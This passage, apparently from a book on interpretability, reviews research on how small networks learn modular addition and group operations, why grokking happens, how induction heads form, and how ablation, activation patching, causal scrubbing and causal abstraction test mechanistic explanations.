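In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks could also reach perfect accuracy with a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock because it adds angles. The new one, the pizza, starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 from the centre, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. It needs only absolute values to treat the two ends of a line alike, and these are easy to build from units that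 replace negative inputs with zero.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the pizza score reflects this weakness:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is the clock score. The first is close to 1 when a and b are near each other on the circle and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite. This is another reason a pizza network needs several circles, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

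Zhong and colleagues tested this on networks that added modulo 59. In one, they fixed the attention heads to give every position the same weight. When they reduced this network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. A network with ordinary attention did not have this weakness. When they varied the strength of attention between these two settings, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary.

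The first explanation was therefore incomplete as a general account of how networks add. Networks may also use more than the two named methods, because only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are not really different. They examined the input to each hidden unit, before the unit replaces negative values with zero. In a clock network, the attention heads should already have multiplied the sines and cosines, so this input should depend only on a + b. In hundreds of networks, with either kind of attention, each hidden unit instead received a wave in a plus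 a wave in b, as the pizza algorithm requires. The same was true of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

If this is right, the first explanation was wrong to give the attention heads a share in the multiplication, at least for networks like these. It could still be right about what comes out of the hidden units. Adding the two waves gives

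$$\cos wa + \cos wb = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

which already contains half the angle of the sum. Absolute values can then double that angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. However, Zhong and colleagues had also measured how far a network's scores depend on the difference between a and b, and their two example networks differed greatly. Two networks might therefore share a first step and still differ in how well the later weights correct for that difference.

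### From addition to shuffling cards

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a more general one. Addition modulo 113 forms a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, in which the order of the operations matters.

In their algorithm, the network assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. To score an answer c, it multiplies the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, then adds up the diagonal of the result. This total is highest when the reverse of c undoes the combined effect of a and b, so the right answer scores highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is the same Fourier score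 as before.

Groups have a limited number of basic kinds of matrix. In a network that combined shuffles, two of the six kinds accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing the matrix product for one of these two kinds from the hidden activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, far worse than guessing. But networks with different random starting weights used different kinds of matrix, and different numbers of kinds. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that we can predict which family a network's mechanism will come from, but not which member of the family.

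*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes this account for shuffles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 paper studied networks trained under identical conditions and found that they relied on cosets. Sorting the 120 shuffles by where they send the top card gives one set of five cosets, each containing 24 shuffles. If the first shuffle sends the top card to third place, and the second sends the third card to fifth, the combination sends the top card to fifth. With enough facts like this, a network could identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

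One natural matrix for a shuffle is a five-by-five table with an entry for each card and place, which is 1 if the shuffle moves that card to that place and 0 otherwise. Each entry also records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. Finding such a matrix in a network's activations fits both accounts, so it doesn't show whether the network multiplies matrices or checks cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked for a description that would unify the earlier ones, and used proofs about the networks to check it.

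This dispute weakens the claim that the formula for S(c) is one instance of a method that networks use for every group. It does not affect the formula itself, which is supported by evidence from addition networks.

### One algorithm behind the others

McCracken and colleagues propose an algorithm that would cover the clock, the pizza and the cosets. It is a looser version of the Chinese remainder theorem. We can identify a number below 91, which is 7 × 13, from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, 3, 10, 17 and so on leave a remainder of 3 on division by 7, and 10, 23, 36 and so on leave a remainder of 10 on division by 13. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

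Because 113 is prime, a network cannot group numbers by their remainder after division by a smaller factor, but it can do something similar. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle. A hidden unit at this frequency can respond whenever the answer lies in one stretch of the circle, such as 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Units at other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer is the number that the responding units' sets have in common.

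They also proved how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses random frequencies with equal weights. For p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than 0.4. If p is ten thousand times as large, 12 frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of more than 1.2. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained on many values of p followed this pattern. In networks with up to four layers, they could usually replace the first-layer units with simple waves without losing accuracy.

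At this level of detail, the first explanation is true but more specific than it needs to be. The general version covers more networks but predicts less about each of them. It predicts that a network will use a few frequencies, but not that a pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on opposite numbers. It also doesn't explain why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all of the roughly p/2 possible frequencies, while adding either a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues, who found this difference, say they don't know why it occurs.

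### How far the case is representative

The revisions barely change the explanation of generalisation. In the clock, pizza and approximate-coset accounts, the network places each number on several circles and scores each answer by how well the circles agree. This is enough to explain why the network succeeds on new pairs, whichever part of it does the multiplying. The explanation relies on an identity that holds for all angles, whereas the explanation for the word-overlap networks relied partly on a fact about the dataset.

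The explanation starts from the trained network and doesn't show why training produced it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because waves can represent modular addition. A short, exact rule doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to generalise, either. Power and colleagues' networks never did so on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

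Grokking also occurs outside modular addition. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on tasks like those Power and colleagues studied. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. But a similar delay doesn't imply a similar mechanism, so these results give no reason to expect circles in a network that classifies photographs.

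The explanation for modular addition was easier to find because researchers already knew the right answers and the mathematics of waves that they recognised in the network. The task has no inputs beyond the 12,769 pairs, so it cannot test whether an explanation holds for new kinds of input. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work even though the network had a single task, while larger networks use many circuits for much harder tasks. Simon and colleagues expect a theory suited to realistic deep learning to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, which is a reason for caution about drawing general laws from modular addition.

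We also have no formula for whether a photograph shows a cow, so explaining why a network succeeds at recognising cows would require facts about the photographs as well as the network. For modular addition, researchers could disagree for years about how the middle of the network works without casting doubt on its success, because every mechanism they proposed gives the right answer to every question. The bracket networks' success on unfamiliar strings, by contrast, depended on which rule each network had learned.

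## Why training settles on one mechanism rather than another

Nanda and colleagues' network fitted its 3,830 training pairs thousands of passes through the data before it could answer new ones, so at first it must have relied on something like a lookup table. Since the table already gave the right answer to every training pair, accuracy on those pairs doesn't explain why a Fourier circuit later replaced it. Understanding the circuit in full detail doesn't explain the change either.

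### The cost of memorising

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the Fourier circuit took over because it gives the same scores with smaller weights, a property they call efficiency. Once the training answers are right, the loss still falls a little as their scores move further ahead of the wrong answers' scores, which pushes the weights up. Weight decay pushes them down through a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. Suppose the lookup table needs weights whose squares sum to 400 to put every right answer 10 points ahead, and the Fourier circuit needs weights whose squares sum to only 100. Training can then cut the penalty by three quarters by strengthening the circuit and weakening the table, without losing confidence on the training pairs.

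Generalisation is delayed only if the generalising circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one right on new inputs and one wrong, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. When the correct table needed smaller weights for the same output but was slower to strengthen, the loss on new inputs fell late, as in grokking. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay. When the correct table needed larger weights than the wrong one, the loss on new inputs never fell.

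Memorising takes more resources as the dataset grows, because every new pair needs a new entry. The Fourier circuit already gives the right answer for new pairs, so it needs no more resources. If memorising needed one unit per pair and the circuit needed 1,400 units in total, memorising would need less for 1,000 pairs, but the circuit would need less for 3,830. The description length of a function that stores random labels also grows with the size of the dataset.

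Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given score, both for memorising and for the Fourier circuit, in one-layer transformers using addition modulo 113. For memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For the Fourier circuit, they used networks whose scores came almost entirely from the expected waves. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the size needed in the Fourier networks stayed level. The size also varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some Fourier networks.

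If this account is right, there is a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than the Fourier circuit. A network that has learned the Fourier circuit should then lose it when training continues on too few pairs, even though it already answers all of them correctly. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full table and then continuing on a small part of it. Accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply from near perfect to near zero at a particular dataset size. As they had predicted, that size was the same whatever the strength of weight decay, since stronger decay raises the penalty on both mechanisms in proportion. They call the effect "ungrokking". It is better evidence for the account than the original delay, which the account was built to explain.

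The theory allows for a network trained on a dataset near the critical size to end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms, but does not require it. Of 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at middling accuracy, including one at 83 per cent.

Varma and colleagues regard their explanation's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, because grokking also occurs without it. They suspect that gradient descent itself also biases training towards the generalising circuit, which would also explain why weaker decay lengthens the delay. They leave open why the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

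### Following the circuit through training

Nanda and colleagues had already followed both mechanisms through training with two progress measures, which change smoothly while accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when researchers keep only the finished circuit's five frequencies in the network's scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only those five frequencies, so it measures how well the network does without the circuit.

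For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, as we would expect of a network that is memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network came to depend on the circuit, although the ordinary loss on training pairs and on new ones hardly moved. The sum of squared weights also fell during this period, as the efficiency account predicts. The loss on new pairs did not drop until passes 9,400 to 14,000, when it fell suddenly and the squared weights fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that this drop came when weight decay removed the memorised answers, after the circuit had formed.

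Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases in a network trained on another group. But a network doesn't always need to remove memorised answers to generalise. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 80 per cent of the addition table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. A network can fit those random labels only by memorising them. With weak weight decay, one network was nearly perfect on the correct training pairs, the corrupted pairs and new pairs at the same time. With five times as much decay, it forgot the corrupted labels and still generalised. With no decay, it fitted every training label but got no new pairs right.

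Researchers can compute the progress measures only after training, because they need the finished network to know which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come.

### Fixed features and learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give a rival explanation of the delay that does not depend on a penalty on large weights. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it generalised late while the overall size of its weights grew. A theory in which weight decay shrinks the weights until the generalising circuit dominates cannot explain this case.

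They argue that such a network begins with nearly fixed features. Its weights move so little that its output is close to

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where w₀ is the random starting weights. The gradient on the right is calculated at w₀, so it works as a fixed list of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. This is called lazy training. The network can often fit the training data in this way, but it generalises badly if the random features don't suit the task. If the weights later move far enough to change the features, it enters what researchers call the rich regime and may find a better solution.

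Kumar and colleagues worked out how many examples a network needs to generalise when it has D inputs and must learn the square of one weighted sum of them. The number grows in proportion to D² if the network's features stay fixed, and in proportion to D if it learns them. For 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 examples with fixed features and some multiple of 100 with learned ones. With a number of examples between these two, a network can generalise only after its features change.

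They controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the data, so the features barely change. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it made grokking disappear, even in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues used. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, therefore treats grokking as the result of a poorly chosen starting point.

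The two accounts can be partly reconciled. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase in which the network reaches the lazy solution and a slow one in which it moves to the rich solution. Weight decay can trigger or speed up that move. Kumar and colleagues' account better explains the length of the delay, but ungrokking is harder to explain with it, because a network that has already learned good features loses them when the dataset shrinks. That loss depends on which solution training eventually settles on, which is what the efficiency account addresses. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it remains unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay or is only correlated with it.

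### Why the network learns waves

Neither account explains why the generalising circuit is made of waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from a general tendency of training towards large margins. The margin on a training pair is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one, and a network's margin is the smallest of these. Doubling all the weights raises the margin, so we compare networks whose weights have the same overall size. A known theorem shows that the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as weight decay becomes very weak.

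They studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. A unit receives one weight for the first number, u, and one for the second, v. When it squares their sum, the only part that depends on both numbers is 2uv. The unit then multiplies its output by a weight w for each possible answer. Morwani and colleagues showed that a unit's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

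$$\sum_{k \neq 0} \hat{u}(k)\,\hat{v}(k)\,\hat{w}(-k)$$

where û(k) is the strength and phase of the wave of frequency k in the unit's u weights, and likewise for v and w. A frequency counts only if all three sets of weights contain it. The sum of the squared strengths is limited, which makes it wasteful to use several frequencies. If a unit puts everything into one, with a strength of 1 in each set, the total is 1. If it splits its weights evenly between two, each strength is 0.71 and the total is 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. The best unit therefore uses a single wave.

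The best network uses every frequency, though. For p = 113 there are 56, and adding their cosines with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5, a lead of about 1.01 per frequency. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network gave a lead of 2.41, or 0.48 per frequency, because some wrong answers still scored well. Other networks answer every pair correctly without using sparse waves, but their margins are smaller.

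The theorem fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that the simplest networks learn all the possible frequencies, but it does not explain why their other networks learned only a few. It also uses an unusual measure of the weights' size, which adds up the cubes of the units' sizes, while ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. The result seems to hold approximately with ordinary weight decay and units that replace negative sums with zero, since Morwani and colleagues found that the strongest frequency then typically made up about 90 per cent of a unit's wave strength.

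A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a dataset containing every pair. It can therefore explain why a network that has to answer all 12,769 pairs uses waves, but not why a network trained on 30 per cent of them finds a rule that covers the rest. The theorem also describes the best solution without proving that gradient descent reaches it.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* starts from the training data instead. For a fixed first number a, the answer is the second number moved a places round the clock. Moving a wave round the clock gives the same wave with a different phase, so each frequency in a unit's weights can grow almost independently of the others. While the weights are small, the growth of a frequency in one set of weights depends on the product of its strengths in the other two. If all three strengths equal s and their phases line up, this simplifies to

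$$\frac{ds}{dt} = C s^2 - \lambda s$$

where C is a constant and λ the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows if s is above λ/C and dies out if it is below.

Small initial differences then grow large. With C = 1 and no decay, a frequency that starts at 0.020 grows without limit by time 50, while one that starts at 0.019 reaches only 0.38. The formula fails before that point because it assumes small weights, but it shows how one frequency can take over a unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove that in squaring units the frequency with the greatest starting strength and the best-aligned phases takes over. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts a related pattern for a whole network, in which the waves emerge one at a time. The network uses waves because of the structure of addition, but which waves it uses depends partly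 on its random starting weights.

### Induction heads in language models

The induction head is the mechanism whose formation researchers have studied most in language models. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If "Var" was followed by "ma" earlier in a text, the head makes "ma" more likely after the next "Var". In the standard form, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. Unlike a stored list of common word pairs, this mechanism works for names that never appeared in training.

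Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues followed 34 language models through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Models with a single attention layer did not go through this change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each position automatically carried information about the token before it, single-layer models went through the change too, and two-layer models went through it sooner. This is good evidence that the step of getting that information to each position had been holding the change back. For the large models, most of the evidence that induction heads caused the improvement was correlational.

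The two steps are of little use separately, which may be why the heads form abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Aaditya Singh and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by fixing parts of the computation in small transformers while the rest continued to train. They traced the sudden change to three interacting subcircuits.

A network may stop relying on an induction head after forming it. Varma and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained without weight decay later switched from using induction heads to using answers stored in their weights. With weight decay, the induction heads remained important. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that efficiency explains this as well, because an induction head works for any token while stored answers become less efficient as the data grows.

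### Developmental interpretability

We can follow induction heads through training because we know what to look for. Developmental interpretability tries to detect the formation of structure without that knowledge, using singular learning theory. Its main tool is an estimate of the local learning coefficient, the λ in the free-energy formula, which is lower when more of the weight settings near a solution have almost the same loss. To avoid confusion with weight decay, it can be written as LLC. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei proposed this estimate in 2023:

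$$\widehat{\text{LLC}} = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\overline{L} - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here w* is the trained weights, n is the number of examples, and L̄ is the average loss at weight settings sampled near w*. Researchers get these samples by taking noisy gradient steps from w*, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to w*.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million weights, and used its turning points to divide training into stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and only later formed induction heads. A change in the coefficient shows that the geometry around the solution has changed but does not identify the new mechanism, so the researchers had to examine the model's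 behaviour and attention heads to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

Later work has extended the method to larger models and to interventions. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues reported in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the coefficient closely tracked how far they could compress models from the Pythia family, some with billions of weights. This connects the coefficient to the compression bounds, but it is a single number for a whole network and does not identify circuits. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet were able to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model by reweighting its training examples. They also used the coefficient to steer which of several perfectly accurate algorithms a network learned for checking brackets. If this holds more widely, it would help with the problem posed by Li and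 colleagues' bracket networks, where the ordinary training data did not determine which rule they learned.

### Learning mechanics

In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues expect results like these to grow into a theory they call learning mechanics. It would explain how gradients move a network's weights, just as mechanics in physics explains how forces move objects. In their analogy, mechanistic interpretability would be the biology of deep learning, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be its psychology.

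They want the theory to begin from the training procedure and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. In one of their examples, the features of a very wide network either stay frozen or continue to change during training, depending on how engineers scale the starting weights and step sizes with width. Kumar and colleagues used the same distinction to explain grokking. It is also useful for training large models, because engineers who choose a scaling that lets the features change can tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

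Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will also support interpretability. Researchers often assume that features are directions, or that a circuit occupies a small part of a network, and a theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific things to explain. For example, Morwani and colleagues proved their theorem to explain waves that Nanda and colleagues had already found.

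Simon and colleagues expect the theory mostly to describe coarse averages over a network, but an explanation of induction heads has to be about particular parts. A theory could predict a model's average loss very accurately without predicting a single circuit. They accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and that current theory covers only systems that are very primitive compared with large language models.

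### Whether a mechanism needs a history

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2022) that researchers who examine only finished networks are like biologists who ignore evolution. They can give a plausible account of a structure's purpose when the structure may be left over from an earlier stage. Simon and colleagues take up the comparison and suggest that the mechanisms in a trained network may be easiest to understand by looking at how training produced them.

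*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), led by Angelica Chen with Saphra and colleagues, gives evidence that training history matters. As BERT models train, some attention heads start to connect grammatically related words, and the models' grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern throughout training, those abilities did not develop properly. But suppressing it only briefly, near the start, produced a better model. Removing the pattern from a finished model could not have revealed both effects, because that tests only what the finished model relies on.

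We can explain what a mechanism does without knowing how training produced it. Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier circuit from the finished network, and their explanation of why it works on new pairs rests on the weights and a trigonometric identity. That explanation would be just as good if someone had set the same weights by hand. Their account of the training phases depended on it, because they derived the progress measures from the finished circuit.

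I think the reply is right about why a particular network gives correct answers, and Saphra is right about why it has the parts it has. For example, we can see from the finished circuit that the sixth strong frequency in the embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network hardly matters to the output. That frequency may be left over from a competition it lost, but we would have to look at how the network was trained to find out.

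## Testing a mechanistic explanation by intervention, and the rivals that pass

Ablations strongly supported Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, but later researchers still disputed how the network multiplies. To judge such an account, we need to know which wrong accounts a test would have ruled out. The four main kinds of test all apply Woodward's idea that we find causes by intervening, but they differ in what they substitute for the network's own activations.

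A very small network is enough to show the differences. Suppose that half of the photographs show grass, and that two units, A and B, each give 1 when a photograph shows grass and 0 when it doesn't. The network outputs "cow" whenever A and B add up to at least 1, so its output is the OR of two duplicate units.

### Removing a part

In an ablation, researchers remove a component and treat a large change in the accuracy, the loss or the score of the right answer as evidence that the component matters. If we set only A to 0, B still gives 1 for every meadow, so the output never changes. Setting only B to 0 doesn't change the output either. If we set both to 0, the network never outputs "cow". A researcher who removed one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered.

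Language models have similar backups. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and when researchers ablate them, other heads take over. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which such backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

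The result also depends on the replacement value, which is usually zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. In the OR network, each unit's average is 0.5. If we replace both units with their averages, they add up to 1 and the network outputs "cow" for every photograph. So on a photograph of a meadow, replacing both units with zero changes the output, but replacing them with their averages does not.

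The exact place where the researcher intervenes also affects the result. In a transformer, a set of weights mixes the outputs of the attention heads in a layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive way of zeroing a head with a corrected one that zeroes the head's output before this mixing. On a simple copying task, the two methods' estimates of the heads' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper recommends comparing each head's effect with that of matched control heads, on data not used to choose the head.

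### Swapping in a value from another input

Activation patching copies activations between a network's runs on two inputs, a clean one that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted one that does not. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. In denoising, the researcher inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. In noising, the researcher inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

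For the OR network, the clean input could be a meadow and the corrupted one a beach. If we run the network on the beach and insert A's value from the meadow (denoising), the output becomes "cow", so A is enough to restore the behaviour. If we run it on the meadow and insert A's value from the beach (noising), the output is still "cow" because B hasn't changed, so A is not necessary. If the network needed both units at once, noising either unit would change the output, but denoising only one would not restore it.

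In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and patched in activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching one module in the first layer raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the output. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third layer also changed the output. Any one of the three patches was enough, so this experiment cannot show that a particular module was needed.

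### How faithful is a circuit?

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance remains. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) for a circuit that they claimed carries out indirect object identification in GPT-2. They measured how far the score of the right name was ahead of the score of the other name:

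$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{average lead with everything else ablated}}{\text{average lead in the full model}} \times 100$$

The circuit scored 87 per cent, where 100 is a perfect score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) and got scores from below zero to above 100.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when activations from another prompt were used instead of averages, and when the ablation ignored the word positions that the circuit specified. The variant that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated connections and respected the positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning that the right name was further ahead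 than in the full model.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, but by 2 and 3 in the circuit. The average lead is 2.5 in both, which gives a faithfulness of 100 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50 and 300, with an average of 175. The circuit matches the model poorly on both prompts, despite the score of 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues found wide variation of this kind in the real circuit, including a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

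Miller and colleagues then used small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known code, so the correct circuit should have been beyond dispute. One of these calculated, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that were x's. One connection in it carried only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so ablating the connection by swapping in its value from another string changes nothing, which implies that it isn't part of the circuit. Ablating it by setting it to zero destroys the position information, which implies that it is. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once their results were compared with the circuit for the kind of ablation they used.

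Some of this sensitivity is therefore reasonable, because different ablations test different tasks. Ablating with zeros tests for everything GPT-2 needs to complete the sentence, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Ablating with averages over similar sentences leaves that part in place and tests only what determines which name it outputs. But we can't learn much about a circuit from a score of 87 per cent unless we know which ablation the researchers used and why.

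### Swapping whatever should make no difference

Ablation tests where a computation happens. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes testing a claim about what the parts compute by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true. The researcher first writes down which parts of the network matter and what information each one carries. They then replace the activation of each part that matters with its value on a random input that matches the current one on that information, and the activation of every other part with its value on any random input. Finally, they compare the average loss with the original. The hypothesis passes if the loss stays about the same, and a large rise means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

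One hypothesis is that A detects grass and B is irrelevant. To test it on a photograph of a beach, we replace A's value with its value on another photograph without grass, which is 0. We replace B's value with its value on a random photograph, which is 1 half of the time. The network is then wrong on half the photographs without grass, or a quarter of all photographs, so the hypothesis fails. Setting B to zero had not shown that B matters. The hypothesis that both units detect grass passes, because every swap leaves both values unchanged.

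Like Salmon's test of relevance, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. If a strip of sky appeared in every photograph with grass and in no others, the false hypothesis that A and B detect sky would also pass. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists this confusion between correlated features as a weakness of the method.

Causal scrubbing is hard to pass in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in networks trained to have very few non-zero weights, which should make them unusually easy to understand. Even these circuits did not fully pass, because activations that were supposed to have the same meaning were often not interchangeable. The researchers therefore relied mainly on mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages.

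### Comparing the network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher proposes where in the network each of the algorithm's intermediate variables is represented. They run the network on one input, replace the activations at one of those places with the activations from a second input, and record the output. They then run the algorithm on the first input, but give the corresponding variable its value from the second. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

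One standard task gives the network two pairs of objects. The network should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm for this might first work out whether the left pair matches. For square, square, circle, star, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. If we replace the result for the left pair with the result from an input where that pair differs, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers yes. If the network stores this result where the researcher proposed, replacing the activations there with those from the other input should also change its answer to yes.

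In the OR network, we could propose that A alone stores whether there is grass. This fails whenever the first photograph shows grass and the second doesn't, because B keeps the output at "cow". It succeeds on the other three combinations, so the accuracy is 75 per cent. If we propose that A and B together store the variable, and swap both, the accuracy is 100 per cent.

A network may spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore use a reversible alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some coordinates and convert back. Gradient descent can find the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. According to Geiger (2025), activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis can all be expressed as forms of causal abstraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest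 standard of this kind and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The full standard covers every possible intervention on the algorithm, but researchers normally test only a sample of swaps between real inputs.

More than one description can get a perfect score. We could describe the OR network as having one variable stored in two units, or two variables, either of which is enough to turn the output on. These descriptions are compatible, because the first merges the two variables that the second keeps separate. It is more worrying if descriptions that contradict each other all pass.

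### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such contradictions in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then tried the two strategies researchers use on larger networks.

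The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates that fitted their activations. A unit may fit several gates. For example, if its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are, it fits OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only what is above 1.5. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

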